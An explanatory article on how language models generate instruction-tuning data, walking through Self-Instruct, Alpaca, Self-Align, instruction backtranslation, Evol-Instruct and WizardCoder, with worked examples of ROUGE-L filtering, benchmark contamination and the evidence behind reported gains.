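# Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and Orca-style agent pipelines: how language models write instruction data, and the risks of training on it

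## What instruction data is and why models came to write it

Instruction data consists of requests, called instructions, paired with good responses. Developers use it to train language models to do what a person asks, a process called instruction tuning. People wrote the first instruction data, but since late 2022 language models have written much of it. In Self-Instruct (2022), a model reads a few example tasks and writes more. In Evol-Instruct (2023), a model rewrites existing instructions to make them harder. AgentInstruct (2024), the method behind Microsoft's Orca-3 model, and Agentic Self-Instruct (2026) start from raw documents and split the work among several models with separate roles. These methods are far cheaper than hiring writers, but they can also pass mistakes, habits and partly memorized test questions from one model to the next.

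### From predicting text to following a request

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model completes text, so it continues a request as it would any other text. Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022) includes an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, might well produce similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since lists of similar prompts are a common kind of document, but it is useless as an answer.

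Instruction tuning continues the training on a different kind of text, requests paired with responses. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) tuned a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 62 existing research datasets. The researchers wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset to turn its examples into plain requests and responses. A sentence and its French version, for example, became a request to translate and the translation. They then tested the model on types of task they had left out of the training. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples first. A version trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did substantially worse, so the improvement didn't come from the extra training alone. In models of 8 billion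 parameters or fewer, the tuning hurt performance on new tasks. Developers now routinely tune models of that size, so the harm probably came from the base models or the data of the time.

What the model learns from each pair depends on the loss, the number that training pushes down. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write out the standard version, which in simplified notation is

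L = −(1/N) · Σ log P(rⱼ | p, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

Here p is the instruction, r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the response, the sum runs over every response token in the dataset, and N is the number of those tokens. A response token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.5 adds about 0.7. The instruction is to the right of the bar because the model takes it as input but is not trained to predict it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts.

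The convention may not be the best one. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens, and the standard weights did not give the best average over five benchmarks in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best weights gave an average relative improvement of about 6.6% over the standard ones. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they picked the best of 35 settings by the same scores they then reported. Whichever weights are used, the formula has no term for whether a response is true, so training pulls the model toward whatever response the data contain.

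OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says its training procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. On that view, a fairly small set of pairs can change a model's behaviour a great deal while adding little to what it knows.

### Why human writers were the bottleneck

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired 40 contractors through a screening test and had them write example responses. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors. The researchers then trained the model further on human rankings of outputs. Graders preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though some of that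 result came from the rankings rather than the written responses. Few groups had the screened workforce and stream of customer prompts to produce similar data, and OpenAI did not release its own.

Wei and colleagues had reused research datasets because writing a large instruction set from scratch would be resource-intensive, but the reused data had less variety. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by use, 45.6% asked for open-ended writing and only 3.5% for classification, a staple of research datasets. They also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and compared it with a GPT-3 trained on the contractors' responses alone. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, graders preferred the FLAN version about 30% of the time.

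Hiring more writers might not have fixed this. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, point out that each new task takes creativity to think up and expertise to answer, and that people tend to come up with tasks that are popular in language research. Hard instructions were scarcer still. *WizardLM* (2023), which introduced Evol-Instruct, conjectures that few annotators are experts and that people tire of writing difficult material. Its evidence for a skew toward easy requests comes from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ordinary users had with ChatGPT, so it doesn't test this explanation about annotators. The skew is a problem for anyone who trains on such data, whatever its cause.

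Instruction data has since shifted a long way toward model-written text. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its open model Olmo 3, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of the instruction data. Of roughly 2.1 million examples, 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a collection that volunteers wrote by hand. People still supply many of the requests, including some 302,000 examples from WildChat, a set of real users' chats, but far fewer of the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that when the developers found answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their mix, they replaced them with newer ones from GPT-4.1.

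### Five steps that the methods share

The methods differ a good deal in their machinery, but they have a common skeleton. A small invented example goes through it like this:

1. Someone supplies a seed, the material that the process starts from. Here it is one task: "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:05. How long is the journey?"
2. A model, the generator, reads the seed and writes a new instruction: "A film starts at 19:50 and lasts 95 minutes. The last bus leaves at 21:20. Can I see the ending and still catch it?"
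3. The generator writes a response: "No. The film ends at 21:25, five minutes after the bus leaves."
4. A filter goes through the batch. It drops a candidate that merely changed 9:40 to 9:45 in the seed, and another that has no response.
5. Developers train a model on the pairs that remain, usually with the loss given above.

Suppose the generator had answered that the film ends at 21:15 and the bus is no problem. A filter that checks length, format and overlap with earlier tasks would miss this error, because catching it requires solving the problem. Much of the later work on these methods therefore focuses on the fourth step.

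The methods differ most visibly in their seeds. Self-Instruct started from 175 hand-written tasks and Evol-Instruct from an existing instruction dataset. AgentInstruct (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024), developed at Microsoft, starts from textbook chapters, web articles and code. Some methods also add the new instructions to the seed pool for the next round.

It matters a lot whether a model trains on its own output or another model's. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write the data and then tuned GPT-3 on it. *WizardLM* used ChatGPT to write the data and trained LLaMA 7B, a much smaller model from Meta, on it. Mitra and colleagues likewise used GPT-4 to teach Mistral 7B. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

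The source of a gain depends on whether a model trains on its own writing or on another model's. When GPT-3 improves after training on its own writing, no stronger model has contributed, so the improvement has to come from what GPT-3 could already do, plus whatever the seeds and the filter add. That fits OpenAI's description of training as unlocking abilities the model already has. When a small student improves after training on ChatGPT's writing, the gain may come from the recipe or from ChatGPT. The *WizardLM* team tried to separate the two. Their starting data came from Alpaca, a Stanford project that had used the Self-Instruct recipe with an older OpenAI model. For the comparison, they replaced the old responses with ChatGPT's, so that ChatGPT had written the responses in both datasets. Tools make the source of a gain even harder to identify. Mitra and colleagues argue that a generator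 with a search engine or a code interpreter can write better responses than the underlying model could alone, and they think large models could improve themselves that way.

### Benchmarks and contamination

Almost every claim about these methods rests on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to score and compare models. Six come up repeatedly:

- MMLU has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students collected them from free online sources for Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.
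- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, consists of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, with about 1,000 of them set aside for testing.
- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions and runs unit tests on the code to see whether it works. It comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*.
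- MBPP is a similar set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks, 500 of them for testing, which Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, gathered from crowdworkers.
- GPQA poses graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily answer them.
- ARC-Challenge is the harder part of a collection of grade-school science questions.

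A benchmark score is meant to estimate how well a model answers questions it has not seen. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or their equivalents in the training data, makes that estimate unreliable. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on the GSM8K test questions themselves, and its score rose from 28.7% to 100%. That increase is not evidence that the model had mastered arithmetic. Concern about contamination predates synthetic data. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because their model had trained on much of GitHub, which already contained solutions to public programming problems.

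Developers therefore search their training data for benchmark items and delete any they find, a process called decontamination. The most common test is n-gram overlap, which looks for a run of n identical words (or tokens) in two texts. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3. One GSM8K question opens with "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", so a training text with the same opening shares a seven-word run with it. Yang and colleagues had a model rephrase the whole question, so that the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". The arithmetic is the same, but the longest run the two full versions share is four words.

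Embedding similarity is meant to catch cases like this. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the test compares two vectors a and b, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). Values near 1 indicate texts close in meaning. The two duck questions should score high, but so might a question about hens that needs a different calculation. Whoever runs the test has to choose a cut-off score, and Yang and colleagues note that a high one misses duplicates while a low one flags text that isn't a duplicate.

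The duck questions are semantic duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use the term for a training item that has the same logic as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In one of their examples, an MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and a file in the training data does the same job with other variable names and a different procedure. Their definition also includes more general problems that the same algorithm solves. Word-matching filters miss most semantic duplicates. Generated data is an obvious place to look for them, because many of these methods ask a generator to do something close to rewording a known problem.

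How far to trust such data depends on the evidence about four risks. The most obvious is error, since a student model trains on wrong responses just as it does on right ones. The second is sameness, which takes longer to show. Mitra and colleagues mention the concern that models degrade when they train on other models' output, and the related concern that a student picks up its teacher's style without its ability. The third is contamination, which can enter through the generator if its own training data included the benchmark. The fourth is that a student may inherit traits of its generator from data in which a human reader would see no sign of them.

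## Self-Instruct: growing a dataset from 175 example tasks

GPT-3 tended to answer a request with more requests, which made it a poor assistant but useful for generating new tasks. In December 2022, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a numbered list of tasks and let it continue the list. Self-Instruct can start from a model that only completes text, because no step requires a model that already follows instructions.

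### One round of the loop

The pool starts with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote. Each has an instruction and one instance, meaning an input (if the task needs one) and an output. If the instruction is to sort a list, the input is a particular list and the output is that list in order. Twenty-five of the 175 are classification tasks, which have a small fixed set of possible answers.

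In each round, a script draws eight instructions from the pool, six that people wrote and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. It numbers them Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list until the script stops it at Task 16, so each call yields at most seven new instructions. The two generated examples are included for variety. The six human-written ones probably keep the list from drifting, since three-quarters of the examples in every prompt come from the original 175, however large the pool grows.

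GPT-3 then labels each new instruction as a classification task or not. The prompt for this step contains 31 correctly labeled seed instructions. For example, detecting hate speech in a Reddit thread is labeled as classification, but ranking countries by population is not.

This decision determines whether GPT-3 writes the input or the output first. For most tasks it writes the input first, but on classification tasks this order tended to produce the same label repeatedly. Given an instruction to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence as the input. A model trained on such data could reach a low loss by always answering "no errors".

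For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order. GPT-3 first lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one. In one example from the prompt, the label "mixed" comes first, followed by a review that praises a restaurant's flavor and complains about its slow service. The reversal didn't fully solve the problem, and the researchers still list difficulty in producing balanced labels as a limitation. Reversing the order also changes the kind of mistake to expect, because GPT-3 may now write an input that doesn't fit its label.

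A set of simple rules then filters the results. An instruction enters the pool only if its word overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rules drop instructions that are too long or too short, or that mention images, pictures or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. They also drop outputs that repeat the input, exact duplicates, and instances that pair the same input with different outputs. Only that last rule checks for correctness, and it detects only contradictions. Whatever survives goes into the pool, where later rounds can draw on it. When one of the researchers checked a sample of the surviving instances, 54% were valid in every part. Agentic Self-Instruct, a 2026 method that reuses the name, has models attempt each task before keeping it.

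Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to generate 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, or about 300 instructions per seed task. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks, compared with 14% of the seeds. The outputs were short, averaging 19 words. Generating the whole dataset cost around $600 at OpenAI's prices at the time, less than a cent per instance.

### What the overlap rule catches

The measure of word overlap is called ROUGE-L. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced it to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have m and n words, LCS/m is the share of the first text that the series covers, and LCS/n is its share of the second. The version that matters here gives the two shares equal weight and combines them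 into

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea", and GPT-3 proposes "Write a short story about the sea". Both have seven words, and they share six in the same order: write, a, short, about, the, sea. The score is 2 × 6 / 14 = 6/7, or 0.86, so the filter rejects the new instruction. Now suppose GPT-3 proposes "Compose brief verse describing the ocean". This has six words and shares only "the" with the poem instruction. The score is 2 × 1 / 13, or 0.15, so the instruction goes into the pool.

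The rule arguably made the wrong choice both times, since a story is a different task from a poem and the brief verse about the ocean is the same task again. ROUGE-L compares words and their order, not their meaning. Comparing word order does help it detect some important changes. In one of Lin's examples, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 against "police killed the gunman", while "the gunman kill police" scores only 0.5. But ROUGE-L counts synonyms as different words, which is also why a reworded benchmark question can get past an n-gram test.

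The rule still makes sense for this loop, because a model that continues a list will often copy an item and change a word, and ROUGE-L detects that kind of repetition with little compute. The filter removes near-copies but still allows considerable overlap. The generated instructions average about 16 words. If two instructions are that length, the filter rejects the new one when 12 or more words match in order (0.75) and accepts it when 11 match (0.69).

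The 52,445 instructions are worded differently, but the number of different tasks must be lower. Wang and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence for variety. Many of the generated instructions have little ROUGE-L overlap with any seed, and the 20 most common main verbs, each with its four most common objects, cover only 14% of the set. The ocean verse would count as new by both measures, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT-3 restated a task it had already written.

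### What GPT-3 gained

Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the data for two passes, with the standard loss. They tested it mainly on 119 English tasks set aside from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1,616 language tasks that 88 contributors assembled. The score is again ROUGE-L, this time comparing the model's output with a reference answer, multiplied by 100. With only each task's definition in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 6.8 before tuning and 39.9 after. InstructGPT-001, an early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, scored 40.8.

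These models are long obsolete, but the result was striking at the time because a model trained on its own writing had scored within a point of one that relied on contractors and private customer prompts.

GPT-3's starting score of 6.8 is lower than the 14.2 scored by a script that simply copies the input. Wang and colleagues looked at GPT-3's outputs and found mostly irrelevant and repetitive text that didn't stop. They had set no stop sequence (a string that ends the output) and allowed up to 1,024 tokens, while the reference answers in this benchmark tend to be short. The formula gives a low score when the output is much longer than the reference answer. If the right answer is one word, and a model gives that word followed by 99 others, the score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 100), or about 0.02, compared with 1 if it had stopped after the first word.

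Wang, Mishra and colleagues had tested the same GPT-3 under easier conditions, with two worked examples added to each prompt and the output capped at 128 tokens. The table shows their results beside the later ones.

| Model | Prompt | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None (copy of the input) | | 14.2 |
| GPT-3 | Definition only | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | Definition and two examples | 45.0 |
| GPT-3 after Self-Instruct | Definition only | 39.9 |
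| InstructGPT-001 | Definition only | 40.8 |
| InstructGPT-001 | Definition and two examples | 52.1 |

So GPT-3 could already score 45.0 with no further training. The examples and the shorter limit raised GPT-3's score by 38 points but InstructGPT-001's by only 11, since InstructGPT-001 had already learned to give an answer and end it. If those 11 points are roughly what two examples teach about the tasks themselves, about 27 of GPT-3's 38 came from answering at all and then stopping. Self-Instruct added 33 points, so on this estimate most of its gain also came from teaching GPT-3 to answer and stop. The estimate is crude because GPT-3 may have had more to learn from the examples, and the runs with examples used 20 items per task while the others used 100.

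Other results from Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Gains on this benchmark levelled off after a few hundred generated instructions, which is enough to teach a habit but very little for teaching the content of 119 unfamiliar tasks. GPT-3 also scored 37.9 after tuning on about 50,000 instances from older research datasets with human-written prompts, nearly the same as it scored after tuning on the generated data, although the two datasets were quite different.

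There is some evidence that Self-Instruct teaches a model more than the habit of answering briefly and stopping. GPT-3 scored 49.5 when the researchers tuned it on the benchmark's own training tasks, and 51.6 when they also tuned it on the Self-Instruct data. The benchmark's training tasks already teach that habit, so the extra two points, though a small difference, probably come from something else in the generated data.

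For the human evaluation, members of the team wrote 252 new instructions for practical tasks, such as writing emails, social media posts and short programs. Two of them graded each response from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid) without seeing which model had written it. With A and B counted as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model scored 5 percentage points below InstructGPT-001 and well above versions of GPT-3 tuned on research datasets. OpenAI's two later InstructGPT models did better still.

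Ratings also depended on whether the model stopped after answering. One test item asked for the rest of a saying that begins "two things are infinite". The answer "the universe and human stupidity" got a B on its own, but a C when the model went on to repeat an unrelated line about schooling.

Self-Instruct may have beaten the models tuned on research datasets partly because its seeds resembled what the graders had in mind. The seeds and the test came from the same circle of people. The average seed had an overlap of 0.34 with the closest of the 252 test instructions, compared with 0.21 with the closest instruction in Super-NaturalInstructions, and one seed instruction appeared word for word in the test (with different questions attached). However, the seeds were meant to resemble real users' requests, which was never the purpose of the research datasets.

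On these 252 instructions, performance kept improving for longer as data was added, nearly levelling off at about 16,000 generated instructions. It rose again when the researchers kept the instructions and inputs but had InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model available to them, rewrite every output. GPT-3 tuned on this version did 10 percentage points better than GPT-3 tuned on its own outputs, but this was no longer self-training because the new outputs came from another model.

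### How others changed the recipe

Three months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on data written by another model rather than by itself. They kept the 175 seed tasks but had text-davinci-003 (which Wang and colleagues call InstructGPT-003) write both the instructions and the responses. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Tuning LLaMA 7B on these to make Alpaca took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. The five student authors then compared Alpaca's and text-davinci-003's answers to the Self-Instruct team's test instructions, without knowing which model wrote which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

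That near-tie is weak evidence that anyone could copy a leading model for $600, since only five people judged the responses, and the requests were fairly everyday. Taori and colleagues warned that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did, so a model can evidently match its teacher in a preference test while getting more facts wrong. For instance, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974. OpenAI's terms also forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, and the team restricted Alpaca to academic research.

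In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) objected that models like Alpaca only appear to do without human labour, because they learn from teacher models that were trained on large amounts of human feedback. Their method, Self-Align, went back to using a single model, LLaMA 65B, which wrote instructions and then answered them with 16 written principles and five worked examples in its prompt. They then trained the model on those answers with the principles removed, so that it would follow the principles without needing them in its prompt.

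Self-Align also changed how the instructions were generated. A loop that only continues a list produces whatever the model tends to write, so Sun and colleagues steered it by topic. They listed 20 types of question that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events, real-time information or the law. The model proposed topics for each type (such as "water"), a script removed duplicates, and the model wrote new instructions for each combination of type and topic. This produced 99,121 prompts, in addition to 267,597 from ordinary Self-Instruct. After filtering, 258,878 pairs remained in total.

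The steering changed which principles the model used. On the ordinary prompts, the model relied heavily on the principles about reasoning, working step by step and creativity, while on the topic-guided prompts it more often used those about reciting relevant knowledge and giving balanced views. People still had to choose the 20 types, so the breadth of the data depended on what they thought to include.

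A team at Meta went further in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), using passages that people wrote for the web as the responses. The model generates an instruction that each passage would answer. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers take real sentences in the target language and have a model produce the source sentences. Self-Instruct handles classification similarly, fixing the answer first and then writing a question to fit.

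The team trained two versions of LLaMA on 3,200 human-written instruction-response pairs from OpenAssistant. One, the backward model, learned to produce an instruction from a response, and it wrote instructions for 502,000 web passages. The other, the forward model, learned to produce a response from an instruction, and it graded each new pair on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a better model on the highest-graded pairs, used it to grade all the new pairs again, and kept 41,821 of them, about 8%.

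Without that selection, adding more pairs did not improve the model, even though people had written every response. Most web passages are not good answers to anything a user would ask, and some of the guessed instructions were poor. Performance kept rising with more data when the pairs were selected and mixed with the 3,200 original ones. The 65-billion-parameter version beat text-davinci-003 in 84% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. A LLaMA model of the same size tuned on 9,000 human-written OpenAssistant examples won 72%.

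Li and colleagues checked the grader against 250 pairs that one of them had labelled by hand, and they report that its precision (the share of its picks that were actually good) was not very high. Training on its picks still helped, so a filter can apparently be useful even when it is not very reliable. But the selected web pairs alone were no better than the same number of OpenAssistant pairs, and the large improvement came only from using both.

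## Evol-Instruct: rewriting instructions to make them harder

The Self-Instruct loop doesn't make tasks harder over time. GPT-3 is given eight tasks and writes more of the same kind, so a pool that starts with everyday requests fills up with more of them. In April 2023, a team from Microsoft and Peking University proposed in *WizardLM* to have a language model rewrite existing instructions instead, mostly into harder versions. They called this rewriting "evolving" and the method Evol-Instruct.

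### One round of evolving

The method starts with a dataset D(0) of N instruction-response pairs. In the first round, a model rewrites every instruction in D(0) and answers the new versions, which gives D(1). Each later round does the same to the previous round's dataset, so M rounds produce M evolved datasets, D(1) to D(M). The team used Alpaca's 52,000 examples as D(0), ran four rounds, and had ChatGPT do both the rewriting and the answering.

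For each rewrite, a script picks one of six operations at random, with equal odds. Five of them make the instruction harder, which the team calls in-depth evolving:

- **Adding constraints** puts one more requirement into the instruction.
- **Deepening** increases the depth and breadth of the question.
- **Concretising** replaces general concepts with more specific ones.
- **Increasing reasoning steps** takes a problem that needs little thought and explicitly asks for several steps.
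- **Complicating the input** adds material to work on, such as a table, a formula or some code.

The sixth operation, in-breadth evolving, is meant to add variety. ChatGPT writes a new instruction in the same domain as the original, on a rarer topic but with similar length and difficulty.

In the prompts for in-depth evolving, the team tells ChatGPT to make the instruction "a bit harder" for systems like itself, while keeping it reasonable and answerable for people. The rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words. The team wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they thought a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model generalise worse. The prompt for complicating the input has no word limit. It uses worked examples instead, one of which turns a five-word request about a database query into a long question with sample rows and a draft query.

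ChatGPT then answers the new instruction, and a filter discards the rewrite in any of four cases:

1. ChatGPT compares the old and new instructions and judges that they have the same requirements, depth and breadth.
2. The response contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which the team takes as a sign that ChatGPT struggled.
3. The response contains only punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the").
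4. The new instruction repeats phrases from the evolving prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

After a failure, the old instruction goes back into the pool, and the next round tries again.

None of the four rules checks whether the new question makes sense or whether the answer is right. The second rule removes short apologies but not wrong answers that are stated confidently. One sample question in *WizardLM* asks how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum. Sound can't travel through a vacuum, so the question has no sensible answer, but it would pass the filter if ChatGPT wrote a normal-looking reply.

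### One instruction through four rounds

Suppose the original instruction is "How much paint do I need for a wall?" In this invented example, the script happens to pick four in-depth operations:

1. Concretising gives "How many litres of white emulsion do I need for a bedroom wall 4 metres wide and 2.5 metres high?"
2. Adding constraints appends "The wall needs two coats, and one litre covers 10 square metres."
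3. Increasing reasoning steps appends "Paint comes in 1-litre tins at £9 and 2.5-litre tins at £16. Which tins should I buy to spend least?"
4. Deepening appends "Would the answer change if half of that wall were a window?"

The instruction has grown from 9 words to 64, and answering it now takes several steps. The wall is 10 square metres, so two coats take 2 litres. Two small tins cost £18, so the large one at £16 is cheaper. With the window, 1 litre is enough, so one small tin at £9 will do. If ChatGPT left out the second coat in round 3, it would recommend one small tin, and the filter would keep that answer. The student can learn more from each response when instructions are harder, but the generator also has more chances to make a mistake.

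If the script had picked in-breadth evolving in round 3, the new instruction might have been about stripping varnish from a staircase, and round 4 would have rewritten that instruction. The chance that all four operations are in-depth is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%. So if every rewrite succeeds, slightly more than half of the chains switch to a new task at least once.

The whole run took 52,000 × 4 × 3 = 624,000 calls to ChatGPT. Each rewrite took three calls, presumably one to write the new instruction, one to compare it with the old one and one to answer it. The run ended with about 250,000 instructions. Four rounds can produce at most 208,000 new ones, so the total must include the 52,000 originals. That leaves about 198,000 successful rewrites, so the filter discarded only about 5% of the 208,000.

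The instructions did get harder. The team had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five people rate a sample of 600 instructions from 1 to 10, with these average scores:

| Rated by | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.00 | 4.63 | 5.48 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 7.08 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 4.31 | 4.68 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| People | 3.15 | 4.55 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.82 |

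The first round raised the human difficulty ratings by 2.4 points, and the other three together raised them by 1.3. After one round, Alpaca's instructions were already harder than the ones real users had shared on ShareGPT.

### How the trained model did

The main rival was Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that another group had tuned on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. To match the size of that training set, the *WizardLM* team drew 70,000 examples at random from their 250,000 and tuned LLaMA 7B on them to create the WizardLM model. About a fifth of the sample would have been original Alpaca examples. The team then collected 218 test instructions, covering 29 skills, from sources such as GitHub, Reddit and ShareGPT. Ten annotators compared answers from WizardLM, Alpaca, Vicuna and ChatGPT without knowing which model had written which.

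WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's. Against ChatGPT, WizardLM won 28.0% of comparisons, lost 40.8% and tied the rest. But on the hardest instructions, WizardLM won 42.9% and ChatGPT won 35.0%. This was surprising because ChatGPT had written most of the responses that WizardLM was trained on.

The choice of test set probably accounts for some of the lead over Vicuna. The team deliberately included more hard instructions than earlier test sets had, and they had trained their model on hard instructions. On the 80 questions that Vicuna's developers had used, the lead was only 3.8 points. The team still had a fair reason to build their own test set, because a test with few hard questions can't measure skill on them well.

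The win over ChatGPT on the hardest items is much weaker evidence. If a quarter of the 218 instructions counted as hard, a gap of 7.9 points would amount to about four of them. When GPT-4 replaced the human judges on the hard items, it preferred ChatGPT. The team attributed this difference to people's liking for tidy formatting. If that is why the annotators chose WizardLM, their choice is little evidence of its ability to solve hard problems. The abstract of the revised 2024 version of the paper no longer mentions a win over ChatGPT.

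Length could have a similar effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that people and models tend to favour longer responses, and that newer benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 correct for this. Complex instructions usually call for long answers, so a student model trained on them will probably write longer responses.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on only the 1,000 Evol-Instruct examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred the result to the same model tuned on all 70,000 examples. Selecting by length also worked on Alpaca's data, which had not been through Evol-Instruct. The model tuned on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses won 71% of 425 human judgments against the model tuned on the full set, even though the judges were told to ignore length. Zhao and colleagues argue that the long responses really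 are better, because their model also beat one that wrote answers of about the same length. If they are right, a student model can win preference tests by learning to give detailed answers, whether or not its training instructions were hard.

Questions with a fixed answer are less open to this problem. For the revised paper, the *WizardLM* team switched to LLaMA 13B and ran nine benchmarks. The table shows four of them. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, so a higher score is better. The Alpaca model in the table was retrained on ChatGPT's responses, using 70,000 examples to match WizardLM.

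| Benchmark | Alpaca 13B (retrained) | Vicuna 13B | WizardLM 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.6 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
| GSM8K | 8.4 | 24.3 | 37.2 | 80.8 |
| HumanEval | 9.2 | 12.5 | 24.0 | 48.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.6 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 47.0 |

The comparison with the retrained Alpaca is the best evidence for the method. The gains in mathematics and code are too large to be chance, and they don't depend on a judge's preferences. They could still come partly from the responses, since instructions that ask for several steps get answers that show them, and a student model that learns to write out its steps will do better at arithmetic. ChatGPT scored about twice as high as WizardLM on both GSM8K and HumanEval, so WizardLM was unlikely to be better at hard problems.

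The choice of seed instructions also mattered. When the team evolved ShareGPT's instructions instead of Alpaca's, the average over the nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 61.9, but the GSM8K score fell from 37.2 to 31.5. In samples of 2,000 instructions, ChatGPT classified 11.8% of Alpaca's as mathematics but only 4.3% of ShareGPT's. Evolving makes a problem harder or swaps it for another in the same domain, so a subject that is rare in the seeds stays rare in the evolved data. Training on all 250,000 examples instead of 70,000 raised the average by only 1.3 points.

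### Rules for code, and rules that a model writes

General operations like "deepen the question" make little use of what is difficult about a particular field. In *WizardCoder*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote operations specific to programming. They kept versions of adding constraints, concretising and adding reasoning steps, and introduced two more. One adds faulty code to mislead the solver, and the other requires a program that uses less time or memory. They grew the dataset from about 20,000 coding instructions to about 78,000. After each round they tuned a model on all the data so far and tested it on separate problems, and they stopped evolving the instructions when the score dropped.

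StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, went from 33.6% on HumanEval to 57.3% after training on this data. Any coding instructions would have produced some of that gain. To measure what evolving added, Luo and colleagues tuned the model on each round's data alone, with 19,000 to 20,000 examples each time. The unevolved seeds gave 45.7%, and the four rounds gave 56.1%, 53.0%, 54.3% and 51.2%. One round of evolving therefore added about 10 points, or 17 of the 164 problems. Luo and colleagues attribute this to greater complexity, because GPT-4 rated the evolved data no more similar to HumanEval than the seeds. Later rounds were no better than the first when used alone, but mixing rounds gave the best results.

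People still adapt the method to new fields by hand. *EvolSQL* (2026) evolves questions about databases in stages. It measures difficulty by counting structures in the query that answers each question, which is more concrete than a rating from 1 to 10. On average, the evolved queries contain 130% more joins (operations that combine tables) than those in BIRD, the dataset it started from.

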